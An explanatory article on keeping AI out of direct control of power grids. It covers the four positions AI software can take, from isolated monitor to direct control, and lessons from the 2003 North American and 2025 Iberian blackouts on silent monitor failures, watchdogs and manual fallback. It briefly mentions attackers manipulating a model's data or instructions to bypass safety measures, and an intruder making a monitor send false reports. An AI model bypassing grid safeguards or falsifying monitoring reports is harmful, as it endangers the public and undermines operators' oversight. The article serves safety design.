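# Keeping AI out of direct control of power grids and other critical infrastructure: human operators, isolated monitors and manual fallback

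## How a grid is controlled and where a person or an AI can sit in the loop

An electric power grid is a network of generators, transmission lines, substations and customers that behaves as one machine. Automatic devices helped run grids long before digital computers existed, and computers have been used for decades. Machine learning and language models are now entering grid control rooms. One way to use them is to have them monitor the equipment and warn or advise the human operators, who keep the authority to act. Aviation and nuclear power have similar arrangements for older kinds of automation. People who favour this approach usually also want the monitors to have no technical route to the equipment, and want a fallback, meaning a way to run the system when its normal computers fail or nobody trusts them.

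Whether the approach makes sense for a decision depends heavily on how quickly the decision must be made, and that depends on fairly basic physics.

### What has to stay in balance

North America has four main grids, or interconnections: Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec. Within each one the generators turn in step, and their shared speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the body that sets reliability standards for these grids, likens frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. Frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. Small drifts happen all day and do no harm, but large ones can cause vibrations that damage turbine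 blades.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which is the back-and-forth flow of energy that builds the electric and magnetic fields in and around motors, transformers and power lines. This energy flows back out a fraction of a second later instead of turning into heat, light or motion. Generators and banks of capacitors supply reactive power. If an area runs short, its voltage drops, and below a certain point it collapses uncontrollably. Automatic relays then cut off customers or disconnect generators to protect the equipment. Too much voltage is also dangerous, because current can arc across insulation. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*, which reproduces a chapter of the official US-Canadian report on the 2003 blackout, reactive power travels only short distances when lines are heavily loaded, so a spare generator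 on the far side of the state may not help.

Operators also have to keep the current on each line within limits. Current heats a line, which makes it stretch and sag, and if it sags into a tree it can short-circuit. Each line therefore has a normal rating and a higher one for emergencies. In most cases operators cannot directly reduce the flow on one line, because current divides among all the paths open to it, with more flowing along paths of lower impedance (roughly, resistance). They usually relieve an overloaded line by changing how much different generators produce, which redistributes the flows.

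Under a rule engineers call N-1, the grid must be able to lose its most important single line or generator at any moment without pushing the remaining equipment past its emergency ratings or stability limits. After such a loss, operators must immediately identify the new worst possible loss and adjust the system so that it could survive that one too. A policy from around the time of the 2003 blackout, described by the Kentucky Public Service Commission, gave them no more than 30 minutes to do this.

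### Layers of control, from milliseconds to hours

Suppose a large generator shuts down because of a fault in its own equipment. Something like this happens every day, and several layers of control respond, most of them before anyone in a control room has read the alarm.

A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a preset limit. For a short circuit, the whole sequence typically takes a few cycles of the current, which is less than a tenth of a second.

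With the generator gone, frequency starts to fall, and the inertia of the remaining generators slows the fall. Their heavy rotors release stored energy to the grid as they slow down, which is more a physical effect than a form of control. NERC assigns this effect to the first 12 seconds. More rotating mass means a slower fall and more time for other responses. Solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through power electronics and lack this inertia, though their controls can imitate it with varying success.

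A governor controls the speed of a single generator, much like cruise control in a car. It responds within milliseconds to seconds to what it senses locally. A typical "droop" setting is 5%, which means that a frequency error of 5%, or 3 Hz, would call for the generator's full output. A dip of 0.03 Hz calls for about 1% of it. In one trace from the Western grid, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss of generation and then began to recover. Governors halt the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. If frequency keeps dropping, under-frequency relays disconnect blocks of customers, some within fractions of a second.

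Getting back to 60 Hz is the job of secondary control, which works over roughly one to ten minutes. The main tool is automatic generation control (AGC), a program in the control centre that sends raise and lower signals to selected generators. It works from a single number, the area control error (ACE), which leaves out small corrections for metering and clock errors in this version:

ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

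Interchange is the power that flows to neighbouring areas, with inflow counted as negative. B is the area's agreed share of the duty to support frequency, in megawatts (MW) per tenth of a hertz, and by convention it is also negative. In NERC's worked example, an area has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310, its B is −50, and frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 and the second is −5, so ACE is −10 − (−5) = −5 MW, and the area should generate 5 MW more. It should do so even though frequency is slightly high, because it is taking 10 MW more from its neighbours than arranged, which outweighs the 5 MW by which it should be helping to lower frequency. Control centres recalculate ACE at least every six seconds.

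Human operators can begin to take part at about this speed. According to NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012), secondary control can come from manual or automated dispatch, and the next layer, which runs from ten minutes to hours, largely involves positioning reserves for the next problem. People used to do more of this work. *Digital Twin + AI*, a set of slides by Choi, Jain and Zhang from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, describes an era when operators did calculations by hand and controlled frequency by telephone.

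Below that boundary, though, no person was ever in the loop. Relays, governors and AGC are *fixed automation*, which follows preset rules and does not learn from data. Nobody approves a relay trip, or could do so in time. So keeping humans in control of the grid cannot sensibly mean having them control everything. The open question is which of the decisions that operators now make over minutes should pass to software that learns from data, and how much authority that software should have.

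### From a sensor to a screen, and back

The computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT.

An instrument transformer in the substation scales the current on a high-voltage line down to a safe size, and an electronic device converts it to a number. A communications link carries the number to a front-end processor at the control centre, a computer that handles traffic with the field devices. The processor passes it to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the operators' main tool for observing and controlling equipment from a distance. Most SCADA systems poll each measurement point in turn, every two to six seconds, so the readings on a screen were not all taken at exactly the same time.

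The reading then goes to the energy management system, a suite of programs that runs on top of SCADA. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) describe the main programs in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*. The state estimator calculates load and generation at every location, including places where a meter has failed, to produce a consistent model of the whole network. Real-time contingency analysis uses that model to test the N-1 rule by calculating what would happen if a given line or generator tripped. An alarm program alerts staff to abnormal conditions. The operator sees the result only after these programs have run, as a coloured line on a diagram or a new entry in a list.

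Commands go the other way. For example, the operator selects a breaker on the display and orders it to open. SCADA sends the order through the front-end processor to the device in the substation, which energises the breaker's mechanism, and a later scan confirms the breaker's new position. For many other instructions, the operator telephones someone at a power station or a neighbouring utility and asks them to act.

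A human operator interprets the grid's readings and decides which commands to send. Choi and colleagues describe this process using a model from the psychologist Gary Klein, in which an experienced operator recognises that the situation resembles an earlier one, recalls what worked then, checks by study or simulation whether it would work now, and adjusts the plan if it would not. This works well on an ordinary day. In a major disturbance, Cassiadoro and colleagues note, hundreds or even thousands of alarms can arrive together, and because the tools have few links with one another, staff have to read each output separately and connect the information themselves. Much of the interest in AI for control rooms comes from this difficulty.

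### Where AI runs today

Engineers often sort industrial computers by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the physical process up to the head office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, maps established and potential uses of AI onto these levels.

| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI |
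|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator displays | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and stored process data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
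| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of combined OT and IT data |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Language models mostly stay at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that operators have exported from the OT network. Grid organisations describe their own use of AI similarly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as giving real-time insights and recommendations to operators who must decide fast. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), a feature from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes human expertise as staying in the loop.

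A Purdue level describes where software runs but not what it is allowed to do. A small model that balances load in a level 1 controller moves equipment, while a far more capable model at level 3 may only be able to display text. A rule that kept AI off the lower levels would therefore not determine whether AI could control equipment.

### Four positions for the same software

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a human-factors paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so it is better to describe a machine's authority stage by stage. On the grid, SCADA has automated most of the gathering, and the state estimator and contingency analysis do much of the analysing. AGC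 performs all four stages, but only for one narrow decision.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the last two. A storm trips one of two parallel lines. The surviving line has a normal rating of 1,000 MW and an emergency rating of 1,200 MW, and it is carrying 1,100 MW. The remedy is to lower generation at the sending end and raise it at the receiving end. The line can carry its present load for about 30 minutes. This is the *time budget*, the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which an action still helps. An AI system could take any of four positions here.

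An AI used as an *isolated monitor* receives data from the grid but cannot send commands to it. The data might, for instance, leave through a one-way gateway, hardware that physically cannot carry anything back. The AI reports that the line is at 110% of its normal rating and that losing a certain transformer would make matters worse. The operator works out what to do and sends the commands through the ordinary SCADA system. An intruder who took over the monitor could make it send false reports or none at all, but could not use it to open a breaker.

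An *advisory system* goes one stage further, into deciding. It recommends cutting 150 MW at one named plant and adding 150 MW at another, perhaps with a simulation of the result. If the operator has to type the new values into a separate system, the adviser can be as isolated as the monitor. If the operator clicks "approve" and the adviser's own software sends the commands, the adviser has a route to the equipment, and only the software's logic prevents it from sending commands without approval. Both the isolated monitor and the advisory system leave a *human in the loop*, which means that no action happens until a person approves or performs it.

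With a *human on the loop*, the system prepares the same plan, announces that it will begin in two minutes, and begins unless the operator stops it. The plan now goes ahead by default, even if the operator is too busy with forty other alarms to review it. The veto's value depends on whether two minutes is long enough for a person to understand the plan and see what is wrong with it.

Under *direct control*, the system's commands reach the generators without a person approving each one. Having a human on the loop is a supervised form of this, but in the full form nobody is watching the particular decision. The system detects the overload, changes the output of both plants within seconds and logs the change. People set the limits within which the system may adjust generators beforehand, and review what it did afterwards.

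In all four cases the relays on the surviving line stay in place and will trip it if the current passes their setting.

### The arguments for and against withholding direct control

The argument for withholding direct control from AI is mainly that an operator can reject a bad recommendation, whereas a bad command changes power flows at once, on a system where trouble can spread very quickly. Learned models also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. CISA and its partner agencies warn that a model loses accuracy as the process drifts away from its training data, that engineers may be unable to establish why it produced a given output, and that an attacker can manipulate its data or instructions so that it bypasses safety measures. Language models usually have some randomness in their output by design, so the same inputs may produce different answers. If many utilities bought the same model,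 one flaw could appear in all of them together. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Staff who no longer run the system also lose the skill to take over manually. Supporters of this argument accept the few minutes that a human decision takes because fixed automation already handles the emergencies that cannot wait.

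The case against requiring a person to approve every AI action is that the grid already depends on machines that act without approval, and its operators are already overloaded. Each decision would have to wait for the slowest and most overloaded part of the system. The time available to respond may also be shrinking as solar farms and batteries, which have no natural inertia, replace generators with heavy rotors. People are not an especially dependable safeguard either. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that operators get bored with repetitive tasks and make mistakes, and that some of the most serious tasks are so rare that an operator may go a whole career without performing one. An operator who has approved five hundred sound recommendations in a row may approve the next without reading it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert,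 without checking. Where it sets in, the approval step adds delay and little protection. People who make this case generally want to limit the AI instead of requiring approval at every step. They favor a narrow range of permitted actions, fixed automation underneath, and a working way for operators to take manual control when the tool goes wrong.

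## The 2003 North American blackout and the alarm system that failed silently

On 14 August 2003 a blackout that began in northern Ohio cut off 61,800 MW of demand and left about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without power. Power took four days to return in some parts of the United States, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

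AI played no part in the 2003 blackout; the software that failed was a conventional alarm program. But the work was divided as people now propose for AI monitors, with software monitoring the grid and human operators deciding what to do. The operators were at their desks and had the authority and about an hour to act, but they got no warning that the program meant to alert them had stopped.

### How the alarms stopped

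FirstEnergy, the utility at the centre of events, ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The afternoon was hot but fairly ordinary. Air conditioners were drawing a lot of reactive power, and from 13:13 a FirstEnergy operator called power stations to ask for help with sagging voltages. At 13:31 a 597 MW generating unit on the shore of Lake Erie shut down, so the area had to import more power over its transmission lines.

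FirstEnergy's control room received its last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program, part of an energy management system the company had brought into service in 1995, stalled while processing one event, and new readings piled up until they overflowed its memory buffers. Engineers at the vendor, GE Energy, needed about eight weeks to find the cause. The Register (2004) reported that they could reproduce the crash only by slowing the system with artificial delays. The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when processes run in a particular order. Two processes had gained write access to the same data at the same moment and corrupted it. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it.

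At 14:41 the server hosting the alarm program failed. As designed, the system then moved everything on that server to a backup, including the stalled alarm program, and 13 minutes later the backup failed too. This was a common-cause failure, because the same fault disabled both servers.

Both failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who finished restarting the main server at 15:08. The startup diagnostics showed every expected process running, and the staff considered the job done. The alarm program was running but still produced no alarms. The task force found no sign that the IT staff had told the control room about the failures or the restart, and the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

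The operators had a few clues on their own equipment. Screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59. Paper strip charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and there is no indication that anyone noticed or reported it. Most of the system was still collecting correct data and passing it to FirstEnergy's neighbours. An operator could have found an open breaker by searching the displays by hand, but on a normal day a lack of alarms meant there was nothing to search for.

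When operators rely on a monitor for warnings, a failed monitor looks the same to them as a calm grid, because neither produces alarms. This is as true of an AI monitor as of an alarm program from the 1990s, and preventing the monitor from controlling equipment doesn't fix the problem.

### An hour of line losses and telephone calls

Four high-voltage lines, each operating at 345 kilovolts, then failed in turn.

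| Time | Line | Loading when it tripped | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% of emergency rating | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% of emergency rating | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% of emergency rating | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Above 120% of rating | Relay response to high current and low voltage |

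The first three lines failed while within their limits, because they touched trees that had grown too tall beneath them. After the first loss, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, because losing Hanna–Juniper as well would push another line past its emergency rating. FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this under the policy then in force, but Hanna–Juniper failed after 26 minutes.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which monitored the grids of many utilities and was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, should also have caught the problem. Its state estimator, which models the whole network from meter readings, was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. The trouble began when the model wrongly showed a line as in service. An analyst corrected this, but he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching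 it back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped, and the model was wrong again. An operator mistakenly told the engineer working on it that the line was in service, which delayed the fix by another 20 minutes. The estimator was back in full automatic operation two minutes before the fourth line in the table tripped.

MISO received signals when FirstEnergy's breakers opened, but its staff missed them. The displays listed the signals as changes in breaker status, and staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. MISO learned of the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line from the log that evening.

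FirstEnergy learned of problems on the grid mainly by telephone. American Electric Power (AEP), the utility at the other end of the Star–South Canton line, called at 14:32 to say that the line had tripped briefly and reconnected. FirstEnergy had no record of it. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that equipment on site had confirmed the event, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. AEP's staff then decided to treat their reading as a fluke.

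From 15:35 the calls came faster. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant rang three times in about ten minutes, the last time to warn that his unit was close to tripping. FirstEnergy's operators now suspected a problem, but they thought it was on somebody else's system. At 15:42 one of them told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick", which is the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer trouble. Three minutes later a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a tree short out a line, but they named the wrong line, which the operator could see was still carrying power. When PJM, the reliability coordinator for AEP, called at 15:56 about a severe overload on the Sammis–Star line, FirstEnergy still thought that "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

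Automation bias only partly explains why the operators trusted their screens over the phone calls. Each caller knew about one part of the problem, while the screens seemed to show the whole grid in good order. FirstEnergy's operators sat in separate rooms and kept separate handwritten logs, so hardly anyone heard more than a few of the calls, and the control room had no wall map to help them piece the reports together. Apt, Lave and colleagues (2004), in *Electrical Blackouts*, object to treating the event as a set of individual mistakes. They point out that nobody had trained the operators to recognise a failure of their own computers, and that investigations of earlier blackouts had found similar weaknesses at other companies.

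### The cascade, and what would have prevented it

The Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57 without touching a tree. It was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that the readings matched its relay's setting for a distant short circuit, and the relay opened the breakers as designed. The grid settled after each further loss for about three minutes. Then two more lines tripped, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, cutting the main paths into northern Ohio from the south and west. Power surged towards Cleveland the long way round Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York, Ontario and Michigan. Relays tripped line after line from 16:10:36, and within ten seconds the north-east had separated from the rest of the Eastern grid. By 16:13 at least 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The task force judged that human intervention cannot stop a cascade once it has started.

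Until 16:05:57, load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest) could have stopped the blackout. The task force modelled a cut of 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon and about a fortieth of what the blackout eventually interrupted. In the model, this cut lowered the loading on the Sammis–Star line from 120% to 101% of its rating. It also raised the voltage at the line's Star end from 90.8% to 95.9% of normal, just above the 95% that the investigators considered the minimum for the area. The investigators also modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW before 15:41. These might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but the modelling indicated that they would have kept Sammis–Star in service.

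The report is not entirely consistent about the deadline. One passage puts it at the loss of Sammis–Star, but according to another, even a large cut may have been too late by 15:46. The time available was therefore between 40 minutes and an hour from the first line loss, or longer if counted from the alarm failure at 14:14, which was itself a reason to be careful.

FirstEnergy's operators lacked both an understanding of the emergency and the means to cut load quickly. NERC policy gave them the right and the duty to cut load, but they could disconnect few customers by remote control, and the company's load-reduction plan depended largely on sending people out to operate switches. The operators had never been through a major disturbance and had no simulator training for one. Northern Ohio also had no automatic scheme to cut load when voltage fell. The operators would have had a reasonable chance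 of cutting enough load if they had understood the situation at 15:05, but it is doubtful that they could have cut 1,500 MW of load in 20 minutes if they had grasped it only at 15:45. NERC later required FirstEnergy to be able to shed that amount within ten minutes of an order.

### How to make a monitor's failure visible

The task force noted that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's had no such feature. The usual method is a *heartbeat*, a short message that the monitor sends at a fixed interval, say every ten seconds, whether or not anything is wrong. If the messages stop, the operator knows that a lack of alarms no longer indicates that the grid is normal.

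The diagnostics at 15:08 showed that the alarm program was running even though it had stalled, and a heartbeat from a small separate routine on the same server could have been just as misleading. A better test uses a device to send a dummy reading through the whole chain every minute and check that it raises an alarm at the other end. FirstEnergy's stalled program would have failed that test at once.

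The heartbeat also needs a *watchdog*, essentially a timer that restarts with each beat and sounds an alarm if it runs out. With a limit of 30 seconds, a watchdog would have alerted FirstEnergy by about 14:15, some 50 minutes before the first line tripped. It should run on separate hardware with its own power supply, or it may fail together with the monitor. It should also alert the operators directly, because in 2003 the automatic pages went to IT staff who did not tell the operators. The watchdog can break as well. One answer is to have it keep a lamp lit, so that the lamp goes out if the watchdog fails.

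The grid's computers cannot check whether a monitor behind a one-way gateway is still receiving their data. They can number each message they send, so that the monitor can show a gap or a stalled feed on its own display. The monitor's heartbeat signal has to reach the control room by a path that does not lead back into the control network.

Neither device helps when a monitor is running but wrong, as MISO's estimator was when staff ran it with a tripped line modelled as in service. To catch this kind of error, operators need a second monitor with independent data from different sensors, and preferably different software, because two copies of one program share its bugs. Shared faults are also a concern with AI, since two products may use the same underlying model. FirstEnergy had something like a second monitor in AEP, whose instruments at the far end of a shared line correctly recorded the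 trip at 14:27, but FirstEnergy had no rule for handling disagreements. A sensible rule would be to assume that the worse reading is true until somebody disproves it.

The last safeguard is a scheduled check by hand. Every half hour, for example, an operator compares a few readings on the screen with what a person at a substation reads off a meter, and looks through the breaker positions without waiting for an alarm. This is slow and dull and takes time from other work, but it relies on almost none of the software that might have failed. A check of breaker positions between 15:08, when the servers were back, and 15:30 would probably have revealed the loss of Harding–Chamberlin with some time left to act before two of the other three lines tripped.

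### Sensors and standards since 2003

Better sensors can supply the independent data. In 2003 some regions were testing phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second and timestamp each reading from a shared clock. They also measure the phase angle, the position of the voltage wave in its cycle. When lines between two places trip, the difference in angle between them tends to widen, so a control room can see strain building in a neighbour's grid without relying on the neighbour's alarms. Conventional systems are too slow to show these changes in detail. The one serving Michigan recorded flows every two seconds and missed the fast power swings of the cascade. Utilities have since installed many more synchronised sensors.

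Apt and colleagues argued for more sensors of all kinds. They calculated that fitting one to every ten miles of US transmission line would cost about $100 million a year, roughly a tenth of the annual cost of blackouts. They also wanted clear signs on every display that the data were fresh, and simpler indicators of danger that suggested actions, even if these were somewhat less accurate. In present terms, they were asking for an advisory system. More data might not have rescued FirstEnergy, though, because accurate readings were already reaching three other organisations that afternoon and none of them worked out what was happening in time.

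The rules changed slowly. In 2003 NERC could not enforce its own standards, but compliance is now mandatory. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* requires transmission operators to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies control room staff when the alarm processor fails. When NERC proposed the standard, it listed the 2003 blackout report among the documents it had considered. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC in the United States, issued its order on 22 September 2016, thirteen years after the blackout, according to a NERC filing from that November.

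The requirement is also fairly loose. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples, and allows the alarm process monitor to be either a separate system or an application within the monitoring system. An application inside the system could fail with it, as FirstEnergy's backup server did. Utilities may offer system specifications as evidence of compliance, though these can show that a watchdog exists without showing that it works.

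### When a monitor raises too many alarms

An obvious response to a silent failure is to make monitors more sensitive, but this leads to the opposite error. Suppose a monitor judges the state of the grid once a minute and wrongly reports trouble in 0.1% of cases, which sounds very good. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so it produces about 43 false alarms a month. If one real event occurs in that month and the monitor catches it, the share of alarms that are real is

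1 ÷ (1 + 43) ≈ 2%.

If real emergencies happened once a month, about 2% of alarms would be real, and an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right about 98% of the time. Real emergencies are rarer than that. With one a year, about 0.2% of alarms would be real. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but the share falls because there are fewer real emergencies to detect.

False alarms also add up across monitors. A control room with 100 monitors, each this accurate, would receive 144 false alarms a day, or one every ten minutes. For this reason, alarm-management standards in process industries such as oil refining limit how many alarms one operator should have to handle in a given period.

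During a disturbance the problem is different, because most of the alarms may be true. One failed line can change voltages at a dozen substations and set off alarms at each, faster than anyone can read them. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Something similar happened at MISO at about 15:00 on the day of the blackout, when its contingency analysis listed several hundred violations. MISO's staff discussed some that concerned FirstEnergy with PJM, but the list did not lead anyone to act in time. Software can help by grouping alarms that share a cause and putting the most urgent first, and this sorting is one of the more plausible jobs for an AI assistant. The risk is that a program that hides unimportant alarms will at some point hide an important one, and the lack of an alarm will again falsely reassure the operator.

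Designers can also reduce false alarms by having the monitor raise an alarm only after, say, three bad readings in a row. If the errors are independent, this cuts the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The real gain is much smaller, because a faulty sensor is usually still faulty a minute later, so the errors are rarely independent. With one reading a minute, waiting for three also delays the alarm by two minutes. FirstEnergy had time for that delay, but the Spanish grid collapsed in 22 seconds in 2025.

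## The 2025 Iberian blackout and the limits of switching by hand

At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025 a transformer near Granada, in southern Spain, disconnected because of high voltage. Twenty-two seconds later the Spanish and Portuguese grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and soon collapsed completely. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. FirstEnergy's operators had most of an hour to act in 2003, but the Spanish operators had almost no time once the disconnections began. Some of the equipment that could have lowered the voltage was idle because a person had to switch it on.

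ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout, and the panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls this the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. It lists many interacting causes, none of them AI, and leaves liability to national authorities. The machines involved were ordinary relays, power converters and switches.

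### The oscillations and the side effect of stopping them

Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW that morning, and solar and wind output was normal for the season. Between 12:03 and 12:08, power and voltage swung back and forth about 0.63 times a second. The panel traced this oscillation to unstable converters in one area of southern Spain. Converters are the power electronics that connect equipment such as solar farms to the grid. From 12:19 to 12:22, large regions of the European grid swung against each other in a slower oscillation, with a cycle of about five seconds.

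Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, they reduced exports and reconnected transmission lines inside Spain. The oscillations died down, but both measures raised the voltage.

This happened because a high-voltage line both consumes and produces reactive power. Its consumption depends on the current and its production on the voltage:

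net consumption = X × I² − B × V²

Here I is the current, V is the voltage, and X and B are fixed properties of the line. Suppose a heavily loaded line consumes 250 MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power) and produces 200, so it takes 50 from the grid. If the current halves, consumption falls to a quarter, or 62.5 MVAr, and the line supplies 137.5 to the grid. Reducing exports has this effect because it lowers the current in the lines. Reconnecting a line adds another source of reactive power and spreads the same current over more lines.

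Surplus reactive power pushes voltage up. The operators had followed the established procedure, and it worked for the problem it was written for. By 12:32, voltages on the 400-kilovolt (kV) network had settled below 420 kV, within the normal European range. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), concludes that other countries should check established procedures for unintended consequences as the grid changes.

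### The last ninety seconds

| Time | Event | Seconds since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points | – |
| 12:32:57 | Transformer trips near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of wind and solar generation | 57 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation trips near Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar starts to trip across five provinces | 1 |
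| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | 2 |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries have opened | 2 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | 3 |

The initial voltage rise came partly from the way Spanish solar and wind farms operated. Most ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a set proportion to the real power they produced, regardless of the voltage. In the 48 seconds after 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it produces, so this reduction removed roughly 100 MVAr of absorption just when the grid needed more. Smaller plants also cut back or disconnected, and some rooftop solar systems probably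 tripped.

The Granada trip made things worse because the plants behind that transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. Without them, the voltage rose further and reached the trip settings of other plants, which also stopped absorbing reactive power when they disconnected. Within 21 seconds of the first trip, Spain had lost about 2,000 MW in the three large events alone.

As Spain lost generation, it drew more power from France, and its remaining generators fell out of step with those across the border. Protection systems detected this and disconnected the lines to France.

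### How much the manual reactors mattered

A shunt reactor is a large coil connected between the high-voltage network and earth. It absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage around it. Engineers call it a static device because it is either on or off. Once it is on, the reactive power it absorbs varies only with the square of the voltage, and nobody can turn it up to counter a sudden rise in voltage.

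In Spain, operators connected and disconnected reactors by hand, which had generally worked well enough. High voltage is most common when lines are lightly loaded, for instance on a sunny day when local solar panels meet much of the demand. These conditions usually develop slowly enough for an operator to choose a reactor, send the command and see its effect.

On 28 April, voltage dipped during the oscillations, and operators disconnected reactors to support it. They later connected reactors to bring the voltage back down, which, according to ENTSO-E, helped to stabilise it until 12:32. At that point about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators could not connect the rest in time.

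This probably mattered, because the panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the idle reactors were a substantial reserve that Spain had already paid for. From 12:32:00, the operators had 57 seconds before the first large trip to notice that this voltage rise was different from the morning's other variations, decide which reactors to connect, and get the switches closed. A device that measured voltage locally and connected a reactor after, say, 15 seconds of high readings would have acted 42 seconds before the trip. The delay would also keep it from switching the reactor on and off with a five-second oscillation.

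Such a device would have needed the right setting, though. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV. An automatic switch set to act at 420 kV would have done nothing. Designers would have to choose a lower threshold, or a trigger based on how fast the voltage is rising, and accept more unnecessary switching on ordinary days.

Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, does not think the reactors were the problem. In its own account, published nine months before the panel's report, it maintains that its reactors and capacitors worked correctly but that static devices cannot make up for missing *dynamic* voltage control (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Dynamic control is the continuous adjustment that a generator makes when its controls sense a change in voltage. Red Eléctrica had scheduled conventional power stations to provide it, and says that some of them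 did not absorb the reactive power the rules required.

The panel's findings support much of this. Several large conventional generators reached the required reactive output less than 75% of the time, and the rules set no standard for how quickly they had to respond and no financial penalty for falling short. Albustami and Taha also cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only the dynamic control of generators, direct-current links and STATCOMs could have limited the rise. (A STATCOM is a power-electronic device that absorbs or supplies reactive power within a fraction of a second.)

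Red Eléctrica has an interest in this argument, and the generating companies have an interest in disputing it. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Aelec, the association of large Spanish utilities, says that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional, synchronous generation and had failed to correct a weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings.

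The reply about static devices is persuasive for the seconds after the Granada trip, when switching in more reactors, even automatically, might have come too late. It is weaker for the minute before, because having more reactors in service by 12:32:50 would have lowered the voltage when the trouble started and perhaps prevented the first trip. The panel did not find that any single factor, including the manual step, caused the blackout by itself.

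Accounts of what the panel recommended also differ. According to Power Magazine, it said grid operators should introduce automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports a more cautious recommendation, that operators should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate.

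### How fixed automation made the collapse worse

The relays that disconnected power plants from the Spanish grid did act very quickly, and they turned a local problem into a national one.

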